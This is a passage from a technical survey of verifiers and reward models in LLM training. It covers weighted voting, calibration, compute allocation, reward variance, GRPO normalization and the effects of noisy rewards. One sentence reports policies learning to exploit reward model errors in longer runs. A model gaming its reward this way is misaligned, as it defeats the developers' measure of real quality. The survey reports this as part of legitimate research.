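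Taubenfeld and colleagues instead tuned the rescaling on labeled data. They weighted each solution by exp(*c* / *T*), where *c* is the model's confidence and *T* is an adjustable "temperature". A very high temperature makes the weights almost equal, as in a majority vote, while one close to zero gives nearly all the weight to the solution with the highest score, as in best-of-*n*. In the example above, 36 wins if *T* is below about 0.72 and 40 wins if it is higher. With ten answers per question, this rescaling increased the computation saved relative to plain voting from 32% to 46% for the best confidence method, and from 20% to 30% for ratings on a scale of 0 to 100.

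Results for weighted voting with trained verifiers are mixed. Sareen, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Putting the Value Back in RL*, trained a single model both to solve problems and to judge solutions. On AIME 2024, weighted voting beat best-of-*n* and majority voting for a model that writes short solutions, provided it wrote at least eight per problem. For a second model, which reasons at length, the main text reports the same pattern, but an appendix reports that best-of-*n* did best. When models that had not been trained as verifiers judged their own solutions, weighted and majority voting both clearly beat best-of-*n*.

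In *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers*, by contrast, switching from best-of-*n* to weighted voting lowered accuracy on all five mathematics test sets for a 7-billion-parameter process verifier, and on the two hardest sets for the probe. On one problem, the probe gave its highest score to the only correct solution out of 16, but that solution lost the vote because no other solution had the same answer. Voting probably helps most when the scores are poor and the correct answer is common, but it can lower accuracy when the verifier is good and the correct answer is rare.

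Voting also needs a reliable way to recognize equivalent answers. On Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems, replacing the symbolic checker with one that agreed with it 89% of the time lowered the accuracy of voting with the probe from 32.1% to 30.1%. Accuracy with the multi-sequence verifier, which was retrained with the less reliable checker, fell only from 34.8% to 34.4%.

*CITE* (2026) proposes a rule for when to stop sampling in a weighted vote. The rule limits the chance of certifying an answer other than the one with the largest average weight. But that answer may still be wrong, and rescaling the scores can give a different answer the largest average weight.

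### Thresholds, abstention and early stopping

A fixed acceptance threshold applies to answers from many problems, so a given score should correspond to the same probability of being correct on all of them. The score need not equal that probability, because a developer with labeled answers can find a good threshold by trial and error. But no single threshold works well if a score of 0.8 means a 95% chance of being correct on easy problems and a 40% chance on hard ones.

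Calibrated scores make it possible to calculate the threshold for returning an answer from the rewards and penalties. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 4, and abstaining earns nothing, as in one of the cases that Stroebl and colleagues studied. Returning an answer then has a positive expected score only if the answer is more than 80% likely to be correct. In the example of 100 answers, the 40 answers scored at 0.9 appear to meet this threshold, with an expected gain of 0.9 − 4 × 0.1 = 0.5 points each. But only 60% of them are correct, so returning them loses an average of 1 point each.

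Selection can also make a calibrated score miscalibrated. In the earlier example with equal numbers of easy and hard problems, 83% of the answers that verifier B accepts are correct, so 0.83 is a calibrated score for them. But with enough attempts, only 67% of the answers that best-of-*n* returns are correct, because half of the returned answers come from hard problems.

A system that reports its confidence in the answer it chooses needs a calibration test on chosen answers. *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* includes such a test for best-of-64, in which the multi-sequence verifier was better calibrated than verifiers that score each answer separately.

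The paper also uses a version of this verifier to stop generation early. The policy generates 64 solutions in parallel. Each time the word "Wait" appears in one of them, the system prompts for an intermediate answer and scores it. Once a score reaches a threshold, the system stops generation and returns that answer. On MATH, a set of competition problems, this matched the best accuracy of the other verifiers with less than half the tokens. The advantage was less consistent on Omni-MATH. The method is practical only because the verifier is fast. A related version scored 16 solutions in 0.006 seconds, while a language model that reads the solutions and picks one needed about 130 seconds.

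Garg, Tekin and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Reasoning*, use a verifier to decide whether more solutions are needed. The verifier reads two solutions together and rates each from 0 to 10, and the policy writes more only if both seem wrong. On AIME 2025, with solutions written by Qwen3-32B, this method reached 77% accuracy with 75% of the tokens that majority voting used.

Garg and colleagues trained the verifier with a reward that treats a rating *v* as the probability 0.1 + 0.08*v* and heavily penalizes confident mistakes. The expected reward is highest when this probability matches the true chance that the answer is correct, so a 90% chance should get a rating of 10, not 9. Their main evidence for calibration is that training widened the gap between the ratings of correct and wrong answers. A wider gap can help with choosing a threshold, but it doesn't show that the ratings match success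 rates.

### Dividing compute among problems

The most demanding use is deciding how many answers to generate for each problem, because the calculation needs the probability itself. If each answer is correct with probability *p*, the number needed for a probability *C* of getting at least one correct answer is

*N* = log(1 − *C*) / log(1 − *p*), rounded up.

If each answer has probability *p* of being correct, a system needs to generate 7 answers for a 99% chance of at least one correct answer when *p* is 0.5, and 44 when *p* is 0.1. If a verifier estimates 0.5 when the true probability is 0.1, the system generates 7 answers and has only a 52% chance of getting a correct one, which the verifier must then select.

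Park and colleagues applied this formula to process verifiers, which can score a partial solution or even the problem alone. They interpreted the score as the probability that the policy will reach a correct answer from that point. Leading process verifiers often overestimated this probability, especially for weak policies and hard problems. One reason is that the probability depends on which policy continues the solution, and the verifier's input does not identify the policy.

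To correct the verifier's scores, Park and colleagues had the policy complete each partial solution several times and counted how often it succeeded. They then fine-tuned the verifier to predict low, middle and high estimates of the success rate. The system uses a low estimate to decide how many answers to generate for each problem, because with a middle one it would generate too few whenever the true success rate was lower than the estimate. They report that this saved computation without reducing accuracy.

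In *Distributional Process Reward Models*, Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald (2026) trained a model to predict the whole range of likely success rates, so a developer can choose how cautious to be without retraining it. They compared it with a version of the earlier method on problems from AIME 2024 and 2025. With one DeepSeek policy, the earlier method's accuracy dropped sharply when the system used estimates above the 80th percentile, while the new method's fell more gradually. The new method substantially improved calibration for process verifiers that already ranked solutions reliably.

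The formula assigns the most computation to the problems the policy is least likely to solve. Park and colleagues mention abstaining or switching to a stronger model as alternatives. Sareen and colleagues vary the length of solutions instead of their number, raising the limit from 1,024 to 2,048 and then 4,096 tokens until the winning answer's score reaches a threshold.

### Scores as training rewards

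In reinforcement learning, the gaps between scores matter as well as their order. Two verifiers can rank three answers identically but lead to opposite updates for the middle one:

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First verifier's scores | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Group-relative advantages | +0.84 | +0.56 | −1.40 |
| Second verifier's scores | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Group-relative advantages | +1.40 | −0.56 | −0.84 |

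GRPO makes answer 2 more likely with the first verifier and less likely with the second. If answer 2 is correct, training with the second verifier penalizes a correct answer even though that verifier ranks the group perfectly.

Some calibration errors don't change the advantages GRPO computes. If every score *r* in a group becomes *ar* + *b*, with *a* positive, *b* cancels when GRPO subtracts the mean, and *a* cancels when it divides by the standard deviation. Both *a* and *b* can differ from problem to problem. For example, a verifier that scores every answer 0.3 too high is badly calibrated, but it gives the same advantages as one without this error.

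In variants that don't divide by the standard deviation, the scale factor *a* remains and makes the updates for that problem larger or smaller. It also remains in the leave-one-out advantage that Sareen and colleagues describe, which subtracts the average reward of the other answers in the group. Nonlinear rescalings, such as square roots, generally change even the normalized advantages. But if a group has only two different scores, any order-preserving rescaling leaves the normalized advantages unchanged.

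Training with normalized rewards does not strictly require a calibrated verifier. Calibration is not sufficient either, because a verifier that scores every answer at the average success rate is calibrated but produces advantages of zero.

### Two code verifiers with similar selection gains

The main experiment connecting calibration with training results is on software repair. In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) trained language models to read the full record of a coding agent's attempt and judge whether it fixed the reported problem. The score is the probability of "YES" divided by the combined probability of "YES" and "NO". Two early versions, A and B, were almost equally useful for selection but gave very different results when used as rewards.

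| | Verifier A | Verifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from selection | 4.7 points | 4.5 points |
| AUC | 0.095 higher than B's | |
| Calibration error | | About three times A's |
| Reinforcement learning | Steady improvement | Unstable, then collapse |
| Training examples | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Successful to failed attempts | 2:1 | 1:4 |
| Source of examples | Several policies and datasets | Off-policy attempts from one dataset |

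Shum and colleagues conclude that selection gains are not enough to judge a verifier for reinforcement learning, and that AUC and calibration matter too. The experiment supports the first claim well, but it can't isolate the effect of calibration, because B was also worse at separating successful attempts from failed ones, often scoring successes low and failures high. The AUC pools 16,000 attempts at 500 tasks, so it doesn't show how well either verifier ranked attempts at the same task. The training algorithm they describe, GSPO, also normalizes rewards within each group of attempts at the same task, so any part of B's calibration error that shifted or stretched all the scores in a group equally would have canceled out.

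A later experiment has the same limitation. Shum and colleagues compared two verifiers as rewards: their final verifier, SWE-RM, trained on about 100,000 attempts, and another trained on 5,000. The other verifier was similarly useful for selection but had lower AUC and worse calibration. On Terminal-Bench, the policy trained with SWE-RM alone scored 31.3%, compared with 15.0% for the policy trained with the other verifier.

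SWE-RM was most useful when combined with unit tests. The combined reward was SWE-RM's score, plus 1 if the tests passed or minus 0.5 if the attempt was unfinished. The policy trained with this reward had a success rate of 54.8% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 51.8% for the policy trained with tests alone. The score can distinguish between attempts with the same test result, which would get equal rewards from tests alone.

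Shum and colleagues also argue theoretically that a calibrated reward gives the same average update as the true correctness labels. A constant score is a counterexample. If a policy solves a problem half the time and every answer scores 0.5, the reward is calibrated but the average update is zero, whereas the true labels would make correct answers more likely. The argument holds only if, among answers with the same score, correctness is unrelated to how each answer would change the policy.

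For preference reward models, Wen and colleagues found almost no correlation between calibration error and the results of optimization. However, they measured calibration by treating the gap between two rewards as the probability that one answer was better. Doubling every reward changes this error but not which answer best-of-*n* picks. Their result is therefore weak evidence about whether calibrated correctness scores help in training.

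Another experiment by Shum and colleagues suggests a better test. They trained verifiers on data with different ratios of successful to failed attempts, then used each verifier to select among 32 attempts by Qwen3-Coder-Max.

| Successful to failed | AUC | Calibration error | Success rate, best-of-32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2:1 | 0.755 | 0.121 | 71.0% |
| 1:1 | 0.734 | 0.157 | 70.2% |
| 1:2 | 0.736 | 0.371 | 69.4% |
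| 1:4 | 0.742 | 0.299 | 71.8% |
| 1:8 | 0.738 | 0.541 | 70.6% |

Calibration error varied more than fourfold, but the success rate after selection varied by only 2.4 points and was highest for a poorly calibrated verifier. One likely reason is that training mostly on failures lowers all the scores without changing their order much. Qwen3-Coder-Max succeeds on 67% of single attempts, which matches the share of successes at the 2:1 ratio of successes to failures.

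The verifiers trained at ratios of 1:1, 1:2 and 1:8 have almost the same AUC but very different calibration errors. Using each as a reward would come closer to isolating the effect of calibration than comparing A and B does. Training policies on one verifier's scores before and after a recalibration that preserves their order would be an even cleaner test.

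## How far apart the rewards are: variance and learning speed

Two reward models that rank every answer identically can also train a policy at very different speeds. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains why. Pairwise accuracy depends only on the order of the rewards, so scoring two answers 0.51 and 0.50 counts the same as scoring them 1 and 0. But the policy gradient, which determines how training changes the policy's parameters, depends on how far apart the rewards are for answers the policy is likely to write. If those answers all get nearly the same reward, the gradient is close to zero, so even a perfectly accurate reward model can train the policy very slowly.

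The proofs apply to rewards from any source, including verifiers of correctness, but all the experiments in the paper use preference reward models.

### Reward variance

Reward variance measures this spread for one prompt and one policy. If *y* and *y*′ are two answers drawn independently from the policy, then

Var(*r*) = E[(*r*(*y*) − mean reward)²] = ½ E[(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*y*′))²]

Reward variance weights each answer by its probability under the policy, so a reward model can score good answers far above bad ones and still have low variance if the policy almost never writes one of the two kinds.

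Suppose a policy can give three answers to a prompt:

| Answer | Probability | Oracle reward | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.52 | 1.0 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.50 | 0.2 |

The first model ranks all three pairs correctly, and the second gets B and C the wrong way round. Their reward variances are about 0.00006 and 0.114. In the simplest kind of policy, each answer has its own adjustable number, called a logit. The logit changes at a rate equal to the answer's probability times its reward minus the average reward, with the subtraction done first. The logit of A therefore rises at 0.0026 with the first model and 0.134 with the second. At the start of training, the average oracle reward rises about 26 times as fast with the less accurate model.

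For this one prompt, multiplying the first model's rewards by 50 would solve the problem. With many prompts, no single factor works if the rewards are well separated on some prompts and almost equal on others. Adam, the usual optimizer, rescales the combined update from a batch of prompts, but *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (2023) points out that prompts with a small spread of rewards still contribute very little to that update compared with the others. Razin and colleagues add that when the true gradient is tiny, an estimate from a few sampled answers may be mostly noise, and scaling up the rewards would amplify that noise too.

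### Three theorems

All three theorems assume exact gradients and infinitely small training steps, whereas real training estimates the gradient from samples. The first applies to any language model that chooses each token with a softmax, as practically all do. It gives a minimum time for the average reward on a prompt to rise by a fixed amount:

time ≥ *C* × *V*^(−1/3)

Here *V* is the reward variance under the starting policy, averaged over the training prompts. *C* depends on the size of the rise, the KL penalty, the maximum length of an answer and how strongly the model's outputs respond to its parameters. If *V* is 1,000 times smaller, the minimum time is ten times longer. The bound applies to the oracle reward as well as the reward used in training. *Vanishing Gradients* had already proved that a small spread makes the gradient vanish, and the new theorem proves that it also can't recover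 quickly. Since the theorem gives only a minimum time, high variance doesn't guarantee fast learning.

The other two theorems need a tabular policy, which has a separate logit for every possible answer, as in the example. In a real model, answers share parameters, so a change to one affects others.

The second theorem states that for any starting policy there is a perfectly accurate reward model that takes arbitrarily long to raise the oracle reward by a given amount, and an almost completely inaccurate one that is much faster. The inaccurate model gives one very good answer a high reward and all the others low rewards that rank them in the wrong order. The time it needs is at most proportional to 1/*q*, where *q* is the starting probability of the good answer, so it is also slow if the policy almost never writes that answer. The full version holds for almost any two accuracies, so the faster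 model can also be the more accurate one. The theorem therefore shows that accuracy alone doesn't determine speed, but not that accuracy is harmful.

The third theorem compares two reward models, each of which rewards a different excellent answer and nothing else. It considers two kinds of starting policy with the same average oracle reward. One kind writes the first answer fairly often and the second almost never, and the other kind does the reverse. Training is fast with the reward model whose answer the policy already writes fairly often and arbitrarily slow with the other, so neither reward model is better in general.

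### An experiment with a flattened reward

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained the language model Pythia-2.8B as the policy and used the reward model ArmoRM as the oracle. They trained five reward models on preference pairs labeled by the oracle, varying how many prompts came with the policy's own answers instead of answers from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. They made a sixth by shrinking the oracle's rewards 1,000-fold on half the prompts. This flattened oracle still ranks every pair correctly.

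They then divided each model's rewards by the standard deviation of those rewards over all prompts together. This makes the total variance about 1, so the reward variance in the table is roughly the share of the variation that lies within prompts. Landesberg measured the same kind of share for judges.

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
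|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of prompts with the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Flattened oracle | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Oracle | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The training algorithm was RLOO, which uses the leave-one-out advantage and doesn't divide by the standard deviation. It used two answers per prompt. After one epoch, the Pearson correlations across the first six reward models were as follows:

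| | Gain in training reward | Gain in oracle reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reward variance | 0.98 | 0.83 |
| Accuracy on the policy's answers | −0.76 | −0.28 |
| Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers | −0.93 | −0.51 |
| Variance and accuracy combined | 0.68 | 0.94 |

The combined measure is the average of the reward variance and the mean of the two accuracies. It predicts the gain in oracle reward best, presumably because variance affects how fast the training reward rises and accuracy affects how much of that rise carries over to the oracle reward. In the first couple of epochs, training on some of the imperfect reward models worked better than training on the oracle, whose reward variance is only 0.256.

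The flattened oracle accounts for part of the negative correlation with accuracy, since it has the highest possible accuracy and the lowest variance. Only one ordering of the six models by gain in oracle reward fits the reported rank correlations, and it places the flattened oracle fifth, ahead of the model that never saw the policy's answers. Without the flattened oracle, the rank correlation between UltraFeedback accuracy and the gain in oracle reward weakens from −0.54 to −0.3. Reward variance and accuracy on the policy's own answers rank the other five models identically, so both have a rank correlation of 0.6 with the gain, and it is impossible to tell from those five models which property mattered.

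Four repeats with a smaller model, Pythia-1B, gave much weaker results. The gain in oracle reward had a correlation of 0.26 to 0.41 with reward variance and 0.29 to 0.89 with the combined measure. In the repeat with the lowest correlations, the five trained reward models had very similar variances, so there was little variation to correlate with the gains.

In another repeat, Razin and colleagues rescaled the rewards so that all the models had the same average variance within prompts. The models no longer differed in the quantity that the first theorem uses, but their original variance still had a correlation of 0.94 with the gain in training reward. Some other property that correlates with the original variance must therefore matter, perhaps how evenly the variance is distributed among prompts.

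High reward variance speeds up learning, but this advantage may not last. In longer runs with the imperfect reward models, the oracle reward leveled off sooner and sometimes fell, as the policy learned to exploit their errors. Policies trained with more accurate reward models also usually reached a given oracle reward with less change, measured by KL divergence. For best-of-*n*, a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal, however close together its rewards are, because it picks the sampled answer with the highest oracle reward.

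### The best reward model depends on the policy

Razin and colleagues also trained six policies with each of four publicly available reward models: GRM-Gemma (RewardBench score 88.4), GRM-Llama (90.9), RM-Tulu (74.5) and RM-Gemma (65.4). The table shows the gain in oracle reward from training with RLOO.

| Starting policy | GRM-Gemma | GRM-Llama | RM-Tulu | RM-Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 0.176 | 0.148 | 0.173 | 0.108 |
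| Pythia-2.8B | 0.140 | 0.167 | 0.131 | 0.094 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.280 | 0.278 | 0.320 | 0.274 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.248 | 0.272 | 0.248 | 0.243 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.105 | 0.124 | 0.097 | 0.101 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.096 | 0.099 | 0.091 | 0.094 |

Three reward models each come first for at least one policy. RM-Tulu is clearly the best for Llama-3.2-1B, despite a much lower RewardBench score than the two GRM models. But some of the other differences are within the variation between runs, and GRM-Llama, which has the highest RewardBench score, comes first for all three of the larger policies. The experiment supports the claim that the best reward model depends on the policy, though choosing the one with the highest RewardBench score would have worked well in most cases.

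High reward variance alone does not ensure a large gain in oracle reward. RM-Gemma had the highest reward variance for all six policies and produced the largest gain in training reward, but it was the least accurate on the policies' own answers. Training with it produced the smallest gain in oracle reward for four policies and the second smallest for the other two.

A larger follow-up by the same group found no simple measure that works across policies. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, trained four policies with each of 13 preference reward models. They adjusted pairwise accuracy to ignore wrong rankings in which the worse answer still scored below the policy's average reward, because training discourages such answers anyway. The adjusted measure usually predicted the gain in oracle reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but its rank correlation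 with the gain stayed below 0.4. Giving more weight to answers the policy was likely to write did not consistently help. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 predicted the gain much less well than accuracy on the training prompts.

The third theorem suggests that reward models from a different lineage may have done so badly in the PPO runs of Malik and colleagues because their rewards separated the policy's typical answers poorly. Measuring reward variance for those models would test this. Whatever the explanation, Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply the training recipe of a top-ranked reward model in their own setup instead of using the published model.

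### Dividing by the standard deviation

GRPO removes much of the problem by dividing by the group's standard deviation, which cancels any uniform scaling of the rewards. The flattened oracle would give almost the same advantages as the original oracle, even on the prompts where its rewards are 1,000 times smaller. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes that with two answers per group, the division keeps only the sign of the difference between their rewards.

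Razin and colleagues repeated part of their work with GRPO, using only the public reward models. The table shows the gain in oracle reward, with the reward variance in parentheses.

| Starting policy | GRM-Gemma | GRM-Llama | RM-Tulu | RM-Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 0.131 (0.405) | 0.067 (0.528) | 0.101 (0.544) | 0.080 (0.549) |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.290 (0.500) | 0.281 (0.562) | 0.274 (0.600) | 0.279 (0.644) |
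| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.150 (0.261) | 0.159 (0.323) | 0.139 (0.299) | 0.140 (0.336) |

The best reward model still differs between policies, but higher variance doesn't go with a larger gain. For Pythia-1B, the reward model with the lowest variance did best. RM-Tulu's clear lead for Llama-3.2-1B disappeared with GRPO, so the best choice may depend on the algorithm as well as the policy. These runs can't show how much GRPO's division helps, because the public reward models also differ in accuracy and their variances are fairly similar. Training with the flattened oracle under GRPO would test this directly.

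Dividing by the group's standard deviation, as GRPO does, can amplify noise. If eight answers are equally good and their scores differ only by small random errors, the division gives those errors as much weight as real differences in quality. It also can't add information that the scores lack. If a reward model separates only answers that the policy almost never writes, nearly every group will lack answers that the model can tell apart.

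Increasing the spread of rewards can still help under GRPO if it changes the relative gaps between them. *Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase* (Yang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) moves the rewards in each group toward the ends of the allowed range while keeping their average. For four equally likely answers with rewards of 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 and a range from 0 to 1, the method gives 1, 0.8, 0 and 0. It never reverses the order of two answers, but it can create ties and leaves at most three different values. With groups of eight answers and two preference reward models, a Pythia policy trained this way reached a higher oracle reward than with ordinary GRPO after the same number of steps. GRPO cancels any uniform stretching, so the benefit must come from the changed gaps. In the example, the normalized advantages change from +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34 to about +1.21,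 +0.77, −0.99 and −0.99.

### Pass-or-fail rewards

For a perfect verifier that gives 1 to correct answers and 0 to wrong ones, the reward variance is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the policy's success rate on the problem. The variance is 0.25 when *p* is 50% and about 0.01 when *p* is 1%. Low variance here comes from the policy and the choice of problems, so a more accurate verifier can't raise it.

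Dividing by the standard deviation partly compensates. If one of eight answers is correct, the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the division triples the advantages. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that, for very large groups, training without the division, as in Dr. GRPO, maximizes the average success rate, while the division weights an improvement on a problem by 1/√(*p*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the success rate on that problem. This weight is 2 at a success rate of 50% and about 10 at 1% or 99%, so GRPO gives more weight to progress on the easiest and hardest problems.

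No division helps when every answer in a group gets the same reward and all the advantages are zero. As *ExTra* (2026) proves, any KL penalty is then the only remaining influence on the update. With a perfect verifier and *G* answers, the chance of such a group is

*p*^*G* + (1 − *p*)^*G*

For groups of eight answers, the chance that all receive the same reward is under 1% when the policy solves the problem half the time, 43% at a success rate of 10% or 90%, and 92% at 1%. With 64 answers, the chance at a 1% success rate falls to 53%, but this requires eight times as much sampling.

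*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) tested an extreme case by training a model only on 190 mathematics problems that it had either always or never solved in 512 attempts. The advantages vanished, and the KL penalty dominated the updates. *COPO* (2025) notes that groups with identical rewards can also become more common during ordinary training, because the policy masters the easy problems and still fails the hard ones. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) measures the problem by the share of prompts whose groups contain at least two different rewards. A developer can compute this share for a given verifier and policy before training.

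A common remedy, from DAPO, is to discard these groups and sample others. This keeps the updates informative, but it may mean discarding much of what a small model generates. *EP-GRPO* (2026) describes alternatives, including a method that predicts which prompts will be uninformative and skips them, and one that computes advantages from the policy's own uncertainty about each token. A verifier error can also create a difference in reward where there should be none. If the verifier accepts one of eight wrong answers, that answer gets an advantage of +2.65 and the others get −0.38 each, so the whole update comes from the mistake.

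Partial credit is another way to separate answers that would otherwise all fail, but it can slow learning. Shang and colleagues prove this for a simplified policy. Suppose the best answer has an oracle reward of 1, a mediocre one has 0.8 and all others have −1. If the policy starts out much more likely to write the mediocre answer than the best one, training first concentrates the policy on the mediocre answer. Reward variance is then close to zero, and the policy may take arbitrarily long to find the best answer. Wrongly scoring the mediocre answer at −1 removes this delay, so some reward errors speed up learning.

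They found the same effect in GRPO training with rule-based checks. Each prompt asked Qwen3-1.7B to satisfy two constraints, such as starting the response with a verb. One reward gave 0.5 for each constraint met, and the other gave 1 only if the response met both. When the model initially met one constraint much more often than the other, partial credit could lead it to learn only the easier one, while the all-or-nothing reward could teach both. When the two constraints were initially about equally easy, both rewards tended to work well. There were exceptions, including cases where partial credit succeeded and the all-or-nothing reward failed. If the policy almost never writes a fully correct answer, an all-or-nothing reward gives it almost no variance to learn from. Shang and colleagues cite earlier work in which starting with partial credit and switching later gave better results.

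## Random errors in the training reward

A pass-or-fail verifier's mistakes bring the average rewards for correct and wrong answers closer together. This effect is easiest to calculate when errors are random, meaning that their probability depends only on whether the answer is correct. The verifier's true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR) are then the same for every problem and every wording of an answer.

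### What the group baseline removes

Let *r*\* be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let *r* be the verifier's reward. A wrong answer earns FPR on average and a correct one earns TPR, so

E[*r* | *r*\*] = FPR + *J* × *r*\*, where *J* = TPR − FPR

*J* is the Youden index. The FPR term is the same for every answer, so it cancels when the training algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward:

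E[*r*ᵢ − mean(*r*)] = *J* × (*r*\*ᵢ − mean(*r*\*))

On average, the policy's training signal is *J* times what a perfect verifier would give. If the verifier accepts 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, the signal is 70% as strong. If *J* is zero, there is no signal, and if *J* is negative, training reinforces wrong answers.

On a test set with equal numbers of correct and wrong answers, static accuracy gives *J* directly:

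accuracy = ½ × TPR + ½ × (1 − FPR) = (1 + *J*) / 2

*J* is 0.7 at a balanced accuracy of 85% and zero at 50%. So when errors are random, balanced accuracy determines the verifier's effect on the average training signal.

A verifier can be accurate on an unbalanced test set and still be useless or even harmful for training. The earlier verifier that accepts everything is 90% accurate but has a *J* of zero. On the same test set, one that accepts 95% of correct answers and all wrong ones is 85.5% accurate, but its *J* is −0.05, so training with it would make the policy worse.

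Even balanced accuracy is informative only if the error rates are similar on every problem. The verifier described earlier, which detects only a problem's difficulty, has a *J* of 0.8 over the whole test set but zero on each problem.

### Slower learning or failure

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out how random errors affect a whole GRPO run. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ. In very large groups, the average advantage of a correct answer therefore exceeds that of a wrong one by *J* / σ. Rad and colleagues treat a problem as a choice among a few recurring ways of solving it, some correct and some wrong. With one of each, the probability *p* of a correct answer changes at the rate

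d*p*/d*t* = η × (*J* / σ) × [*p*(1 − *p*)]²

where η is the learning rate. All the other factors are positive, so the sign of *J* determines the direction. If *J* is positive, *p* rises toward 1, and if *J* is negative, it falls toward 0. Errors that leave *J* positive therefore change the rate of learning but not its "fate". By their estimate, training takes roughly twice as long when *J* is 0.5. The model assumes very small updates and no KL penalty, and it applies only to problems that the policy sometimes solves.

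To test this, they trained Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems, using unit tests as the reward and randomly flipping some verdicts. The model solved about 12.8% of 594 validation problems before training. The table shows its accuracy after 1,410 steps, averaged over five runs.

| *J* | False positive rate | False negative rate | Balanced accuracy | Policy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 45% | 0.16% |
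| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 65% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 65% | 14.6% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 85% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 20.8% |

The change of direction at zero matches the prediction. The near-total collapse at −0.1 is surprisingly severe, and Rad and colleagues suggest that answers cut off at the length limit made it worse. These answers got no reward, which may have lowered *J* further. The experiment doesn't show whether the runs with errors would eventually catch up, because they were still behind when training stopped.

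The two runs with a *J* of 0.3 have the same balanced accuracy but different results. Rad and colleagues connect this difference with their finding that, late in training, wrong answers disappear faster if the verifier never rejects a correct one. But according to that finding, the run with only false positives should have done better, and it did worse.

The standard deviation gives a better explanation. At the starting accuracy of 12.8%, most answers are wrong, so accepting 70% of them greatly increases σ. In very large groups, the advantage gap *J* / σ is 0.68 with only false positives and 1.56 with only false negatives. In groups of eight, the size used in the experiment, the gaps are about 0.60 and 0.75, respectively. The difference is smaller because a verifier that rejects 70% of correct answers accepts nothing in about 73% of groups, which then provide no signal. Under the same model,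 the two kinds of error do equal harm when the policy is right half the time, and false negatives do more harm when it is right more often.

### How many flipped rewards a policy can tolerate

If a fraction *f* of verdicts is flipped at random, *J* is 1 − 2*f*, so flipping 40% leaves a signal one-fifth as strong. Some policies still learn well from a signal this weak. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B with PPO on 57,000 mathematics problems. When they flipped the rewards for a random 40% of questions, accuracy on MATH-500 still rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.0%, compared with 75.9% without flips. With 50% flipped, training failed, as expected when *J* is zero.

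Other policies tolerate much less noise. Llama-3.1-8B's score on MATH-500 fell to zero when 30% of questions had flipped rewards, although *J* was still 0.4. Lv and colleagues attribute this to the model's weaker reasoning ability. The algorithm may also have contributed. A weak policy often gets every answer to a question wrong. If that question's rewards are flipped, PPO can reinforce all the wrong answers, because it compares each reward with a predicted value. GRPO compares each reward with the group average, so the flip would have no effect because the rewards would still be equal.

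Lv and colleagues flipped all the rewards for a question together because they expected flips of single answers to slow learning without much effect on the final result. Later experiments with GRPO suggest the opposite. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (not the paper on rubric judges), Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained two models on MBPP programming tasks with three unit tests each. The reward was the share of tests passed, with a penalty for answers without a code block. They flipped 10% of test results in four patterns. The table shows the best average reward on validation problems, scored without flips.

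| What they flipped together | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.900 | 0.905 |
| All results for all 16 answers to a task | 0.891 | 0.900 |
| One test's results for all 16 answers | 0.893 | 0.891 |
| All results for one answer | 0.864 | 0.866 |
| One test's result for one answer | 0.854 | 0.875 |

Flipping the rewards of single answers lowers performance by 3.0 to 4.6 points, while flipping whole groups lowers it by at most 1.4. The single-answer results come from only one or two runs each, but the algebra suggests why these flips do more harm. Flipping a whole group changes each reward *r* to 1 − *r*, which reverses all the advantages. If this happens with probability *f*, the average advantage is 1 − 2*f* times the correct one. When all 16 answers in a group deserve the same reward, flipping them together has no effect on the update. But if each answer has an independent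 10% chance of being flipped, 81% of such groups have unequal rewards, and their updates are pure noise.

With whole-group flips at rates up to 20%, Qwen3 8B ended within one point of the run without flips. At 30%, it ended about two points below that run. These are averages over several runs on only 90 problems, and the 95% interval at 20% includes a loss of 2.9 points. At 40%, the best reward was 8.3 points lower. Even at 50%, it rose from 0.487 before training to 0.599, presumably because the flips did not affect the penalty for omitting a code block.

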